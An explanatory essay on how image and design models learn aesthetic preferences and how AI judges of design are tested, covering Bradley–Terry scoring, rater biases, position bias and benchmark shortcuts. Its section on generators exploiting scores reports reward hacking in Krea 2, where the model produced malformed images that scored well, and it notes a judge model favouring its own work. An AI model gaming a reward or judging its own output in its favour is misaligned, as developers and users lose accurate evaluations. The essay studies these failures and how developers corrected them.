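For both of the models that Li and colleagues trained, criticism drawn from the recordings led to the sites that people rated highest, even though the agent that read the code listed about 15 problems per site and the other sources only two to four. The recordings also yielded 585 criticisms, while the same people had written only 341. Watching someone hesitate over a page can evidently reveal faults that the person wouldn't think to mention. It also gives the model some contact with users, which an agent revising its own page lacks.

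Quist began by telling Petra that she had set herself the wrong problem, and these systems have little ability to offer that kind of criticism. Li and colleagues told the revising agent to preserve what each site was meant to do, and *UniEvo-VL* requires every new picture to fit the original request, so neither can conclude that the request was wrong. In *CritiqueCrew*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a panel of AI critics with different expert roles that designers can question inside the design program Figma, but the panel starts from product goals that the designer types in. If the festival committee asked for six sponsors' logos and a map, critics like these might find the least harmful place for the map, while Quist would probably question including it, because people don't need a map until they have decided to come.

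## What preference models learn

Most image and design models never get a lesson like Petra's. Their developers train them on records of which pictures people chose or rated highly. The best argument that such records can be enough runs as follows:

1. People acquire taste by seeing many works and having their judgements corrected.
2. Both leave records, namely the works themselves and people's ratings, choices and comments.
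3. A model trained on these records can judge new cases.
4. Such a model has therefore acquired taste in at least one sense.

The conclusion is modest, because learning to predict what people like is already one sense of acquiring taste. Whether the argument also applies to competent judgement depends on whose corrections the records contain, and on whether "new cases" means more of a familiar kind, such as another photograph of a sunset, or something unprecedented, such as the first punk record.

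### Learning by looking

Gustave Caillebotte was a rich Impressionist painter who bought his friends' pictures and left them to the French state. The psychologist Cutting (2003) paired 66 pictures from this collection with 66 others, each by the same artist and similar in style, date and subject. Cutting and an assistant searched Cornell University's library for books containing any of the 132 pictures, and counted 4,232 appearances in 980 books.

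Students tended to prefer whichever picture of a pair had appeared in more books. In one study, 112 students chose it 58% of the time. Familiarity seemed to influence students even when they didn't remember seeing a picture, since those in the first study recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Children aged six to nine, who had had less time to come across Impressionist paintings, showed no such preference.

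To test whether exposure caused the effect, Cutting showed another class the pictures for about two seconds each at the start of 21 lectures. The class saw the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once. Afterwards they chose the more published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% in a similar class that hadn't been shown the pictures in lectures. Cutting concludes that exposure helps keep famous paintings famous, and doubts that the students were detecting quality, because a picture's quality doesn't change between lectures. But exposure changed only about nine choices in a hundred, and Cutting had matched the pairs so closely that they may have differed little in quality.

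Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, tested a much wider gap in quality. They repeatedly showed people paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian, and by Thomas Kinkade, whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". People liked the Kinkades less after seeing them repeatedly, but this did not happen with the Millais paintings. (The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* even reports that people liked the Millais paintings more.) Repeated viewing can therefore reveal a work's weaknesses as well as make it familiar.

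Meskin and colleagues propose repeated exposure as a rough test of bad art, but their own account of planning a follow-up study weakens it. They considered using Armen Eloyan's paintings as examples of bad art, but dropped him because they came to like his paintings more as they saw more of them. If researchers remove every supposedly bad painter whose work grows more likeable with exposure, the remaining painters are likely to confirm the theory whether or not it is true.

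These experiments only partly support the first premise. Exposure changed what people liked, and seems to have improved their taste in the Kinkade case, but nobody corrected the participants' judgements. Models get their corrections from people's choices.

### How choices become scores

Developers usually turn choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Once people have made their pairwise comparisons, three steps follow:

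1. A neural network takes in each work and gives it a score, *s*.
2. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into the probability that a person will choose work *a* over work *b*.
3. The training procedure adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become more probable.

The formula is:

P(a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_a − s_b))

Suppose the network gives the painted festival poster 1.2 and the yellow one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and e^−0.8 is about 0.45, so the probability that a passer-by will choose the painted poster is 1 ÷ 1.45, or 69%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave them unchanged, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own.

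Each choice raises the chosen poster's score and lowers the other's, by more when the choice was unexpected. If the formula gives the painted poster a 69% chance of being chosen, a vote for it moves the scores in proportion to 0.31, while a vote for the yellow one moves them the other way in proportion to 0.69. If 70 people in 100 choose the painted poster, these changes cancel out when the formula gives 70%, which requires a score difference of about 0.85.

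The score summarises a vote. Because the network calculates it from the picture itself, the network can also predict a score for a poster that nobody has compared with anything.

Developers can use the scores to steer a generator, the model that makes the pictures. They can remove low-scoring pictures from its training data, have it make many pictures and keep the highest-scoring ones, or train it to produce pictures that score higher. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate preference model. It uses the same formula but replaces the score with a measure of how much more likely the generator has become to produce a picture since this training began.

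### From photography contests to vision-language models

Early aesthetic models learned from scores rather than pairwise comparisons. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, trace one influential line of these models back to AVA, a dataset that computer scientists collected from an online photography contest in 2012. It contains about 255,000 photographs, each scored from 1 to 10 by an average of 210 voters. The voters were members of the site scoring entries to themed challenges, so they judged each photograph against others on the same theme.

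In 2022 Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the non-profit LAION, used AVA and two smaller collections to train the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. It converts the list of numbers that CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, produces for an image into a single predicted rating. LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion pictures from a collection of 5.86 billion, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on the selection. The contest voters whose ratings went into AVA therefore had a large influence on what AI pictures look like, though they didn't know their votes would be used for training.

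ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 followed in 2023. They were trained on people's comparisons of AI-generated pictures made from the same prompt, and their scores take the prompt into account. Developers were still using all three widely in 2025, along with the LAION predictor. According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), these models are less reliable at ranking pictures from the stronger generators that have appeared since, and they give higher scores to portraits of women, soft focus and high brightness. If so, the drop in reliability counts against the third premise, because taste includes judging unfamiliar cases.

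General-purpose models learned to judge photographs without special training. In early 2024, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, in *Assessing the Aesthetic Evaluation Capabilities of GPT-4 with Vision*, had OpenAI's model sort photographs by whether people's average rating was low, middling or high. It was right about 71% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It did worse when they told it to check three textbook techniques first, such as placing the subject a third of the way across the frame. Telling it to answer as a photographer, an artist or a critic made no clear difference. That model is long out of date, but the results fit the idea that what it had learned about photographs was not a short list of rules.

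HPSv3, from 2025, combines the two approaches by training a vision-language model on comparisons. According to the paper's supplement, its annotators were instructed to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and the match with the text, among other things, and then to "choose the one you prefer". Each choice therefore combines several qualities in a single judgement. Newer systems score these qualities separately. Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, fine-tuned an open vision-language model on its own staff's preferences to judge aesthetics (Lee, Millon and colleagues, *Krea 2 Technical Report*, 2026). It used separate scores for following the prompt, drawing text correctly and avoiding malformed objects.

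### Predicting one person

A model can also learn one person's preferences. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tested the interview-based system mentioned earlier against both other people and the raters themselves.

Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model then asked each of them 35 questions about subjects they liked, pictures that had given them goosebumps, and their likes and dislikes outside art. The same model used the answers, and the photographs whose scores an early version of the system had predicted badly, to write descriptions of features that might matter to that person. A second language model rated how well each description fitted each photograph. The final prediction combined these ratings with the output of an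 ordinary image network fine-tuned on that person's scores.

On 45 photographs held back from training, the system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for the image network alone. On the few photographs that people had given full marks, the system's error was on average 21% smaller than the network's. Abe and colleagues call the interview crucial because the system beat the network by a statistically significant margin only when it used the interview. But without the interview the error was 0.552, so the interview improved the average by just 0.003 points. Most of the success came from the 255 ratings that each person had supplied for training.

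Five other participants also tried to predict each person's ratings, after seeing the same 255 ratings and a summary of the interview. The system did better than the best of the five for 22 of the 30 people, and so did the image network alone. The human predictors tended to err towards their own ratings, so someone who loved a photograph would overestimate how much a person who disliked it would like it. Hume asked critics to set aside their own habits, which may be easier for a system trained afresh for each person.

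More than two weeks later, the participants rated the 45 photographs again. Their new ratings differed from their old ones by more than the system's predictions did. It is tempting to conclude that the system knew these people better than they knew themselves, but there is a simpler explanation. Suppose a person has a steady opinion of each photograph, and mood pushes any single rating up or down at random by an average squared amount *v*. Two ratings of the same photograph then differ by 2*v* on average, in squared terms, because mood affects both. If the system's prediction misses the steady opinion by an average squared amount *p*, it misses the first rating by only *v* + *p*. The system therefore beats the re-rating whenever *p* is smaller than *v*. (The study measured plain rather than squared errors, but the reasoning is the same.)

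If this explanation is right, the system estimated people's steady opinions more accurately than a single rating of their own would, which is useful in a tool that chooses someone's wallpaper. The experiment didn't test self-knowledge, because nobody asked the participants to reproduce their earlier answers. Some of them may also have changed their minds for good reasons, in which case the system accurately estimated an opinion they had since improved on. The study covered only photographs and a small group of mostly male participants, and it didn't measure whether anyone's opinions were sound.

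### One score for people who disagree

Most preference models give each item a single score for everyone, which can misrepresent people who disagree. Suppose half the people in a town love dense psychedelic posters and the other half love plain typographic ones. A third poster uses a pleasant stock photograph. Among those who love psychedelic posters, 70% would choose the psychedelic poster over the photograph, and 95% would choose the photograph over the plain poster. The other half's preferences are the mirror image. Across the whole town, the photograph would get 62.5% of the votes against each of the other posters, so a single score based on everyone's choices would rank it first, even though most people in each half prefer another poster.

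| Comparison | Psychedelic half | Typographic half | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph chosen over psychedelic poster | 30% | 95% | 62.5% |
| Photograph chosen over plain poster | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Psychedelic poster chosen over plain poster | Nearly all | Hardly any | 50% |

The Bradley–Terry formula fits the whole town's choices perfectly if the photograph scores about 0.51 more than each of the other two. A generator trained on that score will make stock-photograph posters, although 70% of each half would rather have something else. The scores also don't show that the town is divided, because they would be the same if everyone mildly preferred the photograph and couldn't choose between the other two.

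The photograph might be a sensible compromise for a festival committee that can afford only one poster, but it makes less sense for an image generator, which can make a different picture for each person. Developers can train a model for each group or person, as Abe and colleagues did, although the designers' choices in DesignPref show that the gain may be small. They could also train a model to predict the spread of votes as well as the average. AVA's creators kept the full range of votes for each photograph and found that the photographs people disagreed about tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann's predictor was trained only on the averages, so it couldn't use the spread of votes to distinguish a daring photograph from a mediocre one.

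Krea chose another solution in 2025 and trained on a single taste. The company's explanation, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), was that merging the choices of a user who loves high-fashion photography and one who loves minimalist drawings gives a result "not biased enough to make either party happy". Krea blamed merged preferences for part of the "AI look", the smooth skin, blurred backgrounds and bland composition that many people had learned to recognise.

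According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, Krea found that fewer than a million carefully chosen pictures worked better than much larger collections of mixed quality. It then trained the model on preferences gathered in-house, because public preference data tended to push pictures towards symmetry, soft textures and dull composition. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model, which the company released with Krea, "opinionated" and says it beat earlier open models in human preference tests and matched one of the company's own closed models.

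That result is surprising if Krea's taste was narrow. In the example of the divided town, either half's favourite poster would lose a vote against the photograph. Perhaps most people disliked the AI look and preferred images that avoided it. If so, Krea had corrected a fault in the public data more than it had taken a side in a disagreement about taste. Both companies were promoting the model, so independent tests would be better evidence.

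Krea has since changed direction and designed Krea 2 to offer many styles. Lee and colleagues complain that image generators have converged on a few defaults. Users of Krea 2 can give it reference pictures, mix their styles and set how strongly each one applies. They now make some of the aesthetic choices that the company made before, though the preference data still come from people inside Krea.

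### Whose taste the score contains

A model trained on people's choices also learns their biases. Taylor and colleagues looked for such biases in the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor by running it on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They examined which ones scored at least 6.5, a threshold researchers often use for high quality.

Only 177 pictures reached 6.5. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, and Hokusai and Hiroshige made more of the 177 than any other artists. None of the 13,054 pictures from the department of Islamic art or the 13,269 from Egyptian art reached 6.5. None of the 6,191 from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.

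Taylor and colleagues describe this as an "imperial gaze", meaning that Western taste is the standard for the world's art. Their figures are also consistent with another explanation, which they partly acknowledge. The predictor gives low scores to photographs of objects, and some departments consist mostly of objects. Only one of 37,709 pictures from European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5. Comparing Persian and Indian paintings with European ones would separate the effect of culture from the effect of photographing objects. Whatever the cause, a developer who filters training data at 6.5 will remove nearly all of this art, and the generator will have less chance to learn it.

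In the LAION collection, pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to pass the 6.5 threshold, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The predictor never receives the captions, so they are only a rough guide to what it responds to in the pictures.

The records that Schuhmann used help to explain these results.

| Training collection | Pictures | Average ratings per picture | Who rated them |
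|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 contest photographs | 210 | Members of an English-language photography site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from the web | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

In the second collection, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings, and most pictures in the last two collections had only one rating. AVA's voters compared photographs within a theme, but Schuhmann treated their votes as absolute scores when training the predictor. Since photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower votes, the predictor may have learned to give lower scores to grim subjects as well as bad photographs. Schuhmann said in a video that he decided how to combine the collections by looking at the results and following his own taste, and he asked for volunteers to improve the work.

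Human critics inherit biases too, as Bourdieu argued, so a model's inherited biases don't show that it can't have taste. But a model's biases can affect more people, who are less likely to know whose taste they reflect. A magazine editor who favours sunsets affects one magazine, and readers can see who made the choices. Schuhmann's predictor shaped the data for generators with millions of users, few of whom could have known that 18 volunteers had helped to define a good picture. Developers could reduce the problem by recruiting raters from more places and publishing who they are, but a wider group of raters will disagree more.

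### When people like the wrong thing

Even a perfectly representative vote would measure only what people like. Taylor and colleagues also ran the predictor on about 81,000 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopaedia of art. It gave scores of at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who specialised in Paris street scenes, but to only one of 762 works by Picasso.

The comparison doesn't establish that the predictor confuses popularity with quality. It was trained mostly on photographs, so it may have failed on Cubism because it had learned so little about pictures of that kind. Cutting's results also raise the possibility that some of Picasso's reputation comes from exposure. But if most people would rather have a Cortès on the wall, a predictor of preferences should give Cortès the higher score, so a developer can't use its scores to judge which painter achieved more.

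Better questions can fix some of this. Annotators told only to "choose the one you prefer" will tend to pick the painted festival poster. More of them should pick the yellow one if they also receive the street brief and see both posters at the size they would appear from across the road. The Bradley–Terry formula works equally well for either kind of choice, and for art directors' choices as well as the public's, so the meaning of the scores depends on whom the developer asked and what the question was.

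Preference data usually record first impressions, as DesignPref's did. People liked Kinkade's paintings more at first than after repeated viewing, so a model trained on quick choices could learn to produce pictures that people soon tire of. A developer could check for this by asking the same people again after they had lived with the pictures for a few weeks. This would cost more, but the training data would better reflect whether a picture's appeal lasts.

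Some errors come from treating something that is usually a fault as if it always were. Lee and colleagues point out that automatic quality filters may reject a blurred photograph even when the photographer wanted the blur, so they used these filters only to remove extremely poor pictures, never to favour those with the highest scores.

### When a generator exploits the score

A preference model does the most damage when developers rely on it heavily. Every score is partly real appeal and partly error. If the two vary equally and independently among a thousand pictures, error will account, on average, for about half of the highest score's lead over the average. The picture with that score is still likely to be good, but not as good as its score suggests.

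Training a generator to raise a preference model's score is riskier than using the score to pick the best of several pictures. The generator can start producing kinds of pictures that nobody compared, for which the score may be wrong by any amount. Further training can then raise the score while the pictures get worse, which is an example of reward hacking.

When Lee and colleagues rewarded only aesthetics and prompt-following while training Krea 2, the generator could learn to make pictures that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or garbled lettering. People notice such faults at once, but the general-purpose vision-language models used as judges often missed them. The team trained another model to find these faults and added its score to the reward. This is a developer's account of its own work, not a controlled experiment, though faults such as extra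 fingers are easy to verify.

DPO has no separate preference model to exploit, but Lee and colleagues found that it can still make pictures worse. It rewards the generator for widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected pictures, and the generator often did this by becoming less likely to make either. For example, the training objective improves if the probability of the chosen picture falls by a tenth and that of the rejected one falls by half. This is fine when both pictures are poor, but when both are good, the generator becomes less likely to make good pictures. The team saw fine-grained visual flaws late in training as a result, and changed the method to limit this effect.

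A generator can also raise its score by repeating one safe style. Krea 2 includes a language model that expands a user's short prompt into a detailed description, and the team trained it partly on how good the resulting pictures looked. The language model tended to settle on a single style that scored well whatever the user had asked for. Each picture can still look good on its own, so a judge that scores pictures one at a time can't detect the repetition. Lee and colleagues added a reward for variety among pictures made from the same prompt. They tried phasing this reward out during training, but the pictures quickly grew alike again once it became too small, so they kept it until the end.

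## How to test whether design judgements are reliable

When Krea's developers trained a generator against their AI judges, they found that the judges missed extra fingers. It takes less work to look for such weaknesses before anyone relies on a judge, and most of the same checks work for human experts.

Reliability is giving the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed, and validity is measuring the intended quality. A judge who always picks the bluer of two posters is reliable, but the verdicts don't show which poster people can read from across the road. Low reliability also limits validity. If a judge scores the same posters twice, the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, and the two sets of scores correlate at *r*, then the scores can't correlate with the posters' real quality above √*r*. If *r* is 0.5, the limit is about 0.71.

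### Experts who tasted the same wine three times

Human experts are a sensible baseline, but they are less consistent than their reputations suggest. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed four years of a contest in which 65 to 70 expert judges a year tasted in panels of four. The organisers hid three samples from the same bottle among the 30 wines each panel received. Only about one judge in ten kept the identical samples within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. The awards depended solely on the wine in only about half of the panels.

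A follow-up paper, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009), proposed a minimum standard of 0.7 on weighted kappa, a measure of consistency that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges in the two studies it considered would have met that standard. The threshold is Hodgson's own suggestion, and tasting thirty wines probably impairs judgement more than looking at thirty posters does. Still, an AI judge that sometimes contradicts itself may be no less consistent than a respected expert. To find out, a tester has to give both of them the same works twice.

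### The steps of a test

A high score on a test of taste can have many causes besides taste. The table lists the steps of a thorough test and the false explanation each helps to rule out.

| Step | False explanation |
|---|---|
| Choose experts in the field and give everyone the same brief | The judge and the experts were answering different questions |
| Collect the experts' verdicts separately | One confident expert swayed the others |
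| Estimate the human ceiling | The judge scored badly because it is poor, when the experts themselves were split |
| Show each pair in both orders | The judge favours one position |
| Hide names and origin | The judge responded to a reputation or a label |
| Add faults of known severity | The judge was right for irrelevant reasons |
| Repeat some of the questions | The judge had a lucky run |
| Use new works and new fields | The judge had memorised the answers, or its developer had tuned it to them |
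| Compare verdicts with outcomes | The judge was right because it shared the experts' mistakes |
| Optimise designs against the judge and have experts inspect the winners | The judge's success on ordinary designs will carry over to designs made to please it |

For a street poster, the experts should include people who have designed for the street, and the brief should state how far away the readers will be. Each expert should decide alone, without seeing vote counts. The human ceiling is how often a new expert would agree with the panel whose verdicts are used to score the AI judge. If a new expert would agree with the panel on only 70% of pairs, an AI judge that scores 68% is close to the ceiling.

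The tester must also decide whether to ask for ratings or comparisons. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts do both. Their collection, PPaint, contains 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five experts per category rated every painting in it from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each expert also compared 612 of the category's 1,225 possible pairs on the same five criteria, with ties allowed, for a total of 45,900 comparisons across all experts and categories.

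The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's *W*. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.2 when five people rank at random. It came to 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The average correlation between two experts' rankings follows from *W* and the number of experts, *m*:

average correlation = (*mW* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 1)

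With five experts, this gives about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. When the researchers split the experts into two groups, the groups' rankings also matched more closely for comparisons (0.836) than for ratings (0.757).

A likely reason is that one expert's 4 can mean the same as another's 3, whereas both mean much the same by "this one is better". The experts had also made many more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons kept their advantage when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of each. Comparisons also worked better when the judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open AI model. Its average correlation with the experts' combined scores was 0.504 when it rated the paintings and 0.638 when it compared them in pairs.

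Comparisons alone can't show whether the best of fifty paintings is any good, or whether it would beat the best painting in another category. The researchers therefore used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points on the scale. With these fixed points, the scores from two standard ways of converting comparisons differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without them. A festival committee could use comparisons to pick the winner and a few ratings to decide whether to reject all the entries.

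### Position bias

Comparisons are prone to position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears. A test can correct for this by showing each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counting the judge as right only if it picks the better work both times. A judge that guesses then scores 25% on average (½ × ½). A judge that always picks the first option scores 0%, because it is wrong in one of the two orders. Under the usual rule, which scores each choice separately, both would score 50% if the better work came first half the time.

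In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to engineering and research decisions rather than designs. They define taste as the ability to choose the better direction in a long task before the results are known. They searched records of AI agents at work for forks, points where the work could go two ways. Some forks came from two attempts at the same task that took different directions, one of which succeeded and one of which failed. Others came from a single attempt in which the agent gave up on one approach and then succeeded with another. They give the model under test the task, the work up to the fork and the two options, then check its choice against the recorded outcome.

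The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right in both orders on 59.7% of the 502 questions. A judge who knew the answer to 46% of the questions and guessed at the rest would score about the same, because a guesser gets both orders right a quarter of the time. The models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible at the point where the two options diverged, but 21.0% when it took substantial later work to show which option was better. Letting two of the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

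Pan and colleagues also tried to remove questions that could be answered from the wording alone. They gave four other models just the two options, without the task or its history, and discarded a question if all four chose correctly. This check is also useful for design tests, where a caption such as "cluttered early draft" would reveal the answer. However, it keeps every question whose wording points to the wrong answer, so a model that relies on wording could score below 25%.

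Showing each pair in both orders can completely change how a result is interpreted. Bougie and colleagues tested their interface-judging system PerceptUI, which learned from written explanations, and other models on 300 pairs of interfaces from a collection called WiserUI-Bench. Each pair had been through an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions to different visitors and counts how many take a desired action, such as signing up. The models had to pick the version that won. The table shows the percentage of pairs they judged correctly.

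| Judge | Winner shown first | Winner shown second | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Always choosing the second | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| o1 | 16.6 | 97.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 84.6 | 26.4 |
| GPT-5 | 33.9 | 89.8 | 31.1 |
| InternVL-2.5-38B | 55.7 | 60.0 | 34.6 |

A test that always put the winner second would have made o1 look almost perfect. By the stricter rule, it did worse than guessing, and Claude Opus 4.6 did barely better. These are no longer leading models, but the table shows how much test results can depend on the order of the options.

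The figures also show how often each model changed its answer when the order changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on 26.4% of pairs and wrong in both on 13.7% (100 − 28.1 − 84.6 + 26.4). It therefore gave the same answer in both orders on only about 40% of pairs, and about two thirds of those answers were right. By the same calculation, GPT-5 was right on 81% of the pairs where its answer was stable, and o1 on 93%, although o1's answer was stable on only about 17% of all pairs. Guessing would be right on half. These models had evidently learned something about interfaces, which their preference for the second position hid, though the stable answers may have come from easier pairs. A developer could ask such a judge twice and treat a changed answer as a tie, but would then get no verdict on most pairs.

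This arithmetic can also expose errors in published results. Bougie and colleagues report that PerceptUI was right on 62.1% of pairs when the winner came first, 86.4% when it came second and 44.3% in both orders. But the first two scores imply that it was right in both orders on at least 48.5% of pairs (62.1 + 86.4 − 100). The three numbers can't all describe the same set of answers, so PerceptUI's lead over the other models needs checking.

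### TasteBench and its shortcuts

The most instructive test of taste so far is TasteBench, whose creators published its faults. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of the test, which consists of 250 pairs of a better and a worse item. (It is unrelated to Taste-Bench, the set of questions in *The Tasteful Agent*.) Of these pairs, 80 come from visual work such as posters and photographs, 60 from branding, 60 from books and 50 from technology, such as diagrams and product interfaces. Three human experts chose the item in each pair that was better crafted, more coherent or more appropriate to the brief, and were told to ignore its popularity. The majority's choice became the answer key.

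The researchers then tried strategies that involve no judgement. Whoever assembled the pairs had usually put the better item first, so always choosing item A scored 0.956. It was right on every book, brand and technology pair and on 69 of the 80 visual ones. A rule based only on telltale words in the file names scored 0.912. People who prepare such collections tend to put words like "good" or "final" in file names, and a model that receives the names can use them.

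The team shuffled the order of the items in each pair before testing five vision-language models, so the better item came first about 47% of the time. All five models still scored 1.0 on books, brands and technology.

| Judge | Visual pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing A, before shuffling | 0.863 | 0.956 |
| File-name rule | 0.850 | 0.912 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.900 | 0.968 |
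| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.875 | 0.960 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.863 | 0.956 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.838 | 0.948 |

Claude Sonnet 5's score is exactly what a person would have got on the original file by choosing A every time. The shuffling rules out that explanation for the models' results, but it doesn't prevent a model from using the file names. Any model that received them could have got a perfect score on brands and technology from the names alone, though not on books.

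Wu, Zeng and colleagues think the perfect scores arose mainly because the pairs were too easy. The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, whereas the designers in DesignPref often disagreed. Easy pairs can't show which models judge design better. The researchers advise treating a category in which every model gets full marks as unmeasured rather than solved.

All the differences between the models come from the visual pairs, where the best model made 7 mistakes and the worst made 13. GPT-5.6 Terra leads Claude Sonnet 5 by a single pair. The experts agreed almost completely on the visual pairs, so every model missed some differences that people found clear. The models' visual scores fell to between 0.675 and 0.825 on a harder subset of 107 of the 250 pairs. The team chose many of the visual pairs in that subset because these same models had got them wrong, so the lower scores were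 expected and don't measure skill independently.

A larger test would help to separate good judges from slightly better ones. With 250 pairs and a true score near 60%, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, and reducing it to three takes about 1,000 pairs. But harder pairs matter more, since every model would again get full marks on a thousand easy ones.

TasteBench recommends publishing the scores from always choosing A and from choosing by file name next to the models' scores, so readers can tell whether a shortcut would have worked. Hiding the designer's name, the price and whether a person or an AI made the work removes other shortcuts, though a model may still recognise famous works.

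### Faults added on purpose

Expert verdicts can show whether a judge picked the better poster, but not whether it did so for a relevant reason. A tester can check this by introducing one known flaw into a sound design. *VisAudit* (2026) does this with charts. It changes one thing in the code that draws a correct chart and leaves the underlying table and written summary unchanged. Other AI models then check that there is enough evidence to detect the flaw.

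Tests should also vary the severity of a flaw. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) corrupts images with one flaw at a time, such as blur or noise, at five levels of strength. The festival committee could similarly make the date on the yellow poster thinner in five steps. A judge that responds to legibility should lower its score further at each step. The step at which the score first drops measures what Hume called delicacy, and the committee could compare it with the step at which designers first object.

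Some changes intended as faults don't make a design worse. Shifting a column may even improve a dull layout, so people should check that each change does harm. *Tampered ML* (2026) has a good procedure for this, though it is about the design of machine-learning experiments. Reviewers receive the original and the altered version without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the change was and mark it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. Researchers should also check that artificial faults resemble the ones designers make. An and colleagues, who trained models to find faults in graphic designs, compared their artificial faults with ones that professionals had marked in working drafts.

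The test also needs harmless changes, such as adding a narrow border. If a judge marks down 90% of the damaged posters and 85% of the harmlessly altered ones, it is mostly detecting edits of any kind.

### Calibrating an AI judge on human rankings

The same model can judge better or worse depending on what its developers show it and ask of it. In *PixelBench*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) calibrated a model to judge pixel art, the blocky style of early video games. Twelve AI configurations each completed 100 tasks, such as drawing a seaside scene or making a character throw a punch. Ten people with professional art backgrounds then ranked the twelve entries for every task without knowing which model had made each one. The interface shuffled the starting order for each person.

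The judge was GPT-6 Astra. It scored one picture at a time from 0 to 100, so it had no pair of positions to choose between. The researchers measured how well the order of its scores matched the raters' average order with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when half the pairs are reversed. The version they used also adjusts for ties. They made three successive changes to the judge's instructions and inputs.

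| Version of the judge | Agreement with the raters (tau) |
|---|---|
| Score the enlarged picture for overall quality | 0.528 |
| Add a thin transparent margin, which changes how the model divides up the picture | 0.532 |
| Add written criteria for each type of task | 0.544 |
| Show a reference picture of the same subject | 0.557 |

The total gain of 0.029 in tau is small. Twelve entries make 66 pairs, so it means about one more correctly ordered pair per task. The written criteria helped with new drawings but seem to have made the judge slightly worse at assessing edits. The choice of model had a larger effect. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, tau was 0.058 lower with Claude Opus 5 as the judge and 0.144 lower with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But GPT-6 Astra used a very high reasoning setting and Claude Opus 5 a low one, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two.

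Interpreting the 0.557 requires knowing how well people do. Hong and colleagues left out one rater at a time and compared that person's rankings with the average of the other nine. They also compared the judge's rankings with that average, and repeated both comparisons for all ten raters. The raters scored between 0.465 and 0.649, with an average of 0.578. The judge scored 0.554, better than three of the ten people. Ignoring ties, the judge put about 78% of pairs in the same order as the panel, compared with 79% for the average rater. On this task, the judge predicted the panel's opinion about as well as another artist would have.

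The researchers developed the judge's instructions using earlier pictures and their own team's rankings, then left them unchanged when they tested the judge against new raters' rankings of new pictures. Otherwise, they might have kept rewriting the instructions until they happened to fit the new rankings. Like the judge, eight of the ten raters had reference pictures, which may have brought their opinions closer to the judge's. The two raters without them still ranked the twelve configurations in almost the same order as the others.

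GPT-6 Astra was both a contestant and a judge, and it ranked its own work first. Nine of the ten raters and both of the other AI judges also ranked it first overall, which makes its verdict less suspicious, but self-preference could still have widened its lead. A cautious developer would leave a judge's own work out of the competition or use a different judge for it.

Averages are much easier to get right than individual verdicts. Across all 100 tasks, the judge's ranking of the twelve configurations had a correlation of 0.958 with the human ranking, because errors on single pictures largely cancelled out. A company could rely on a judge like this to choose between image models, but an artist asking which of two drawings is better would get a wrong answer fairly often.

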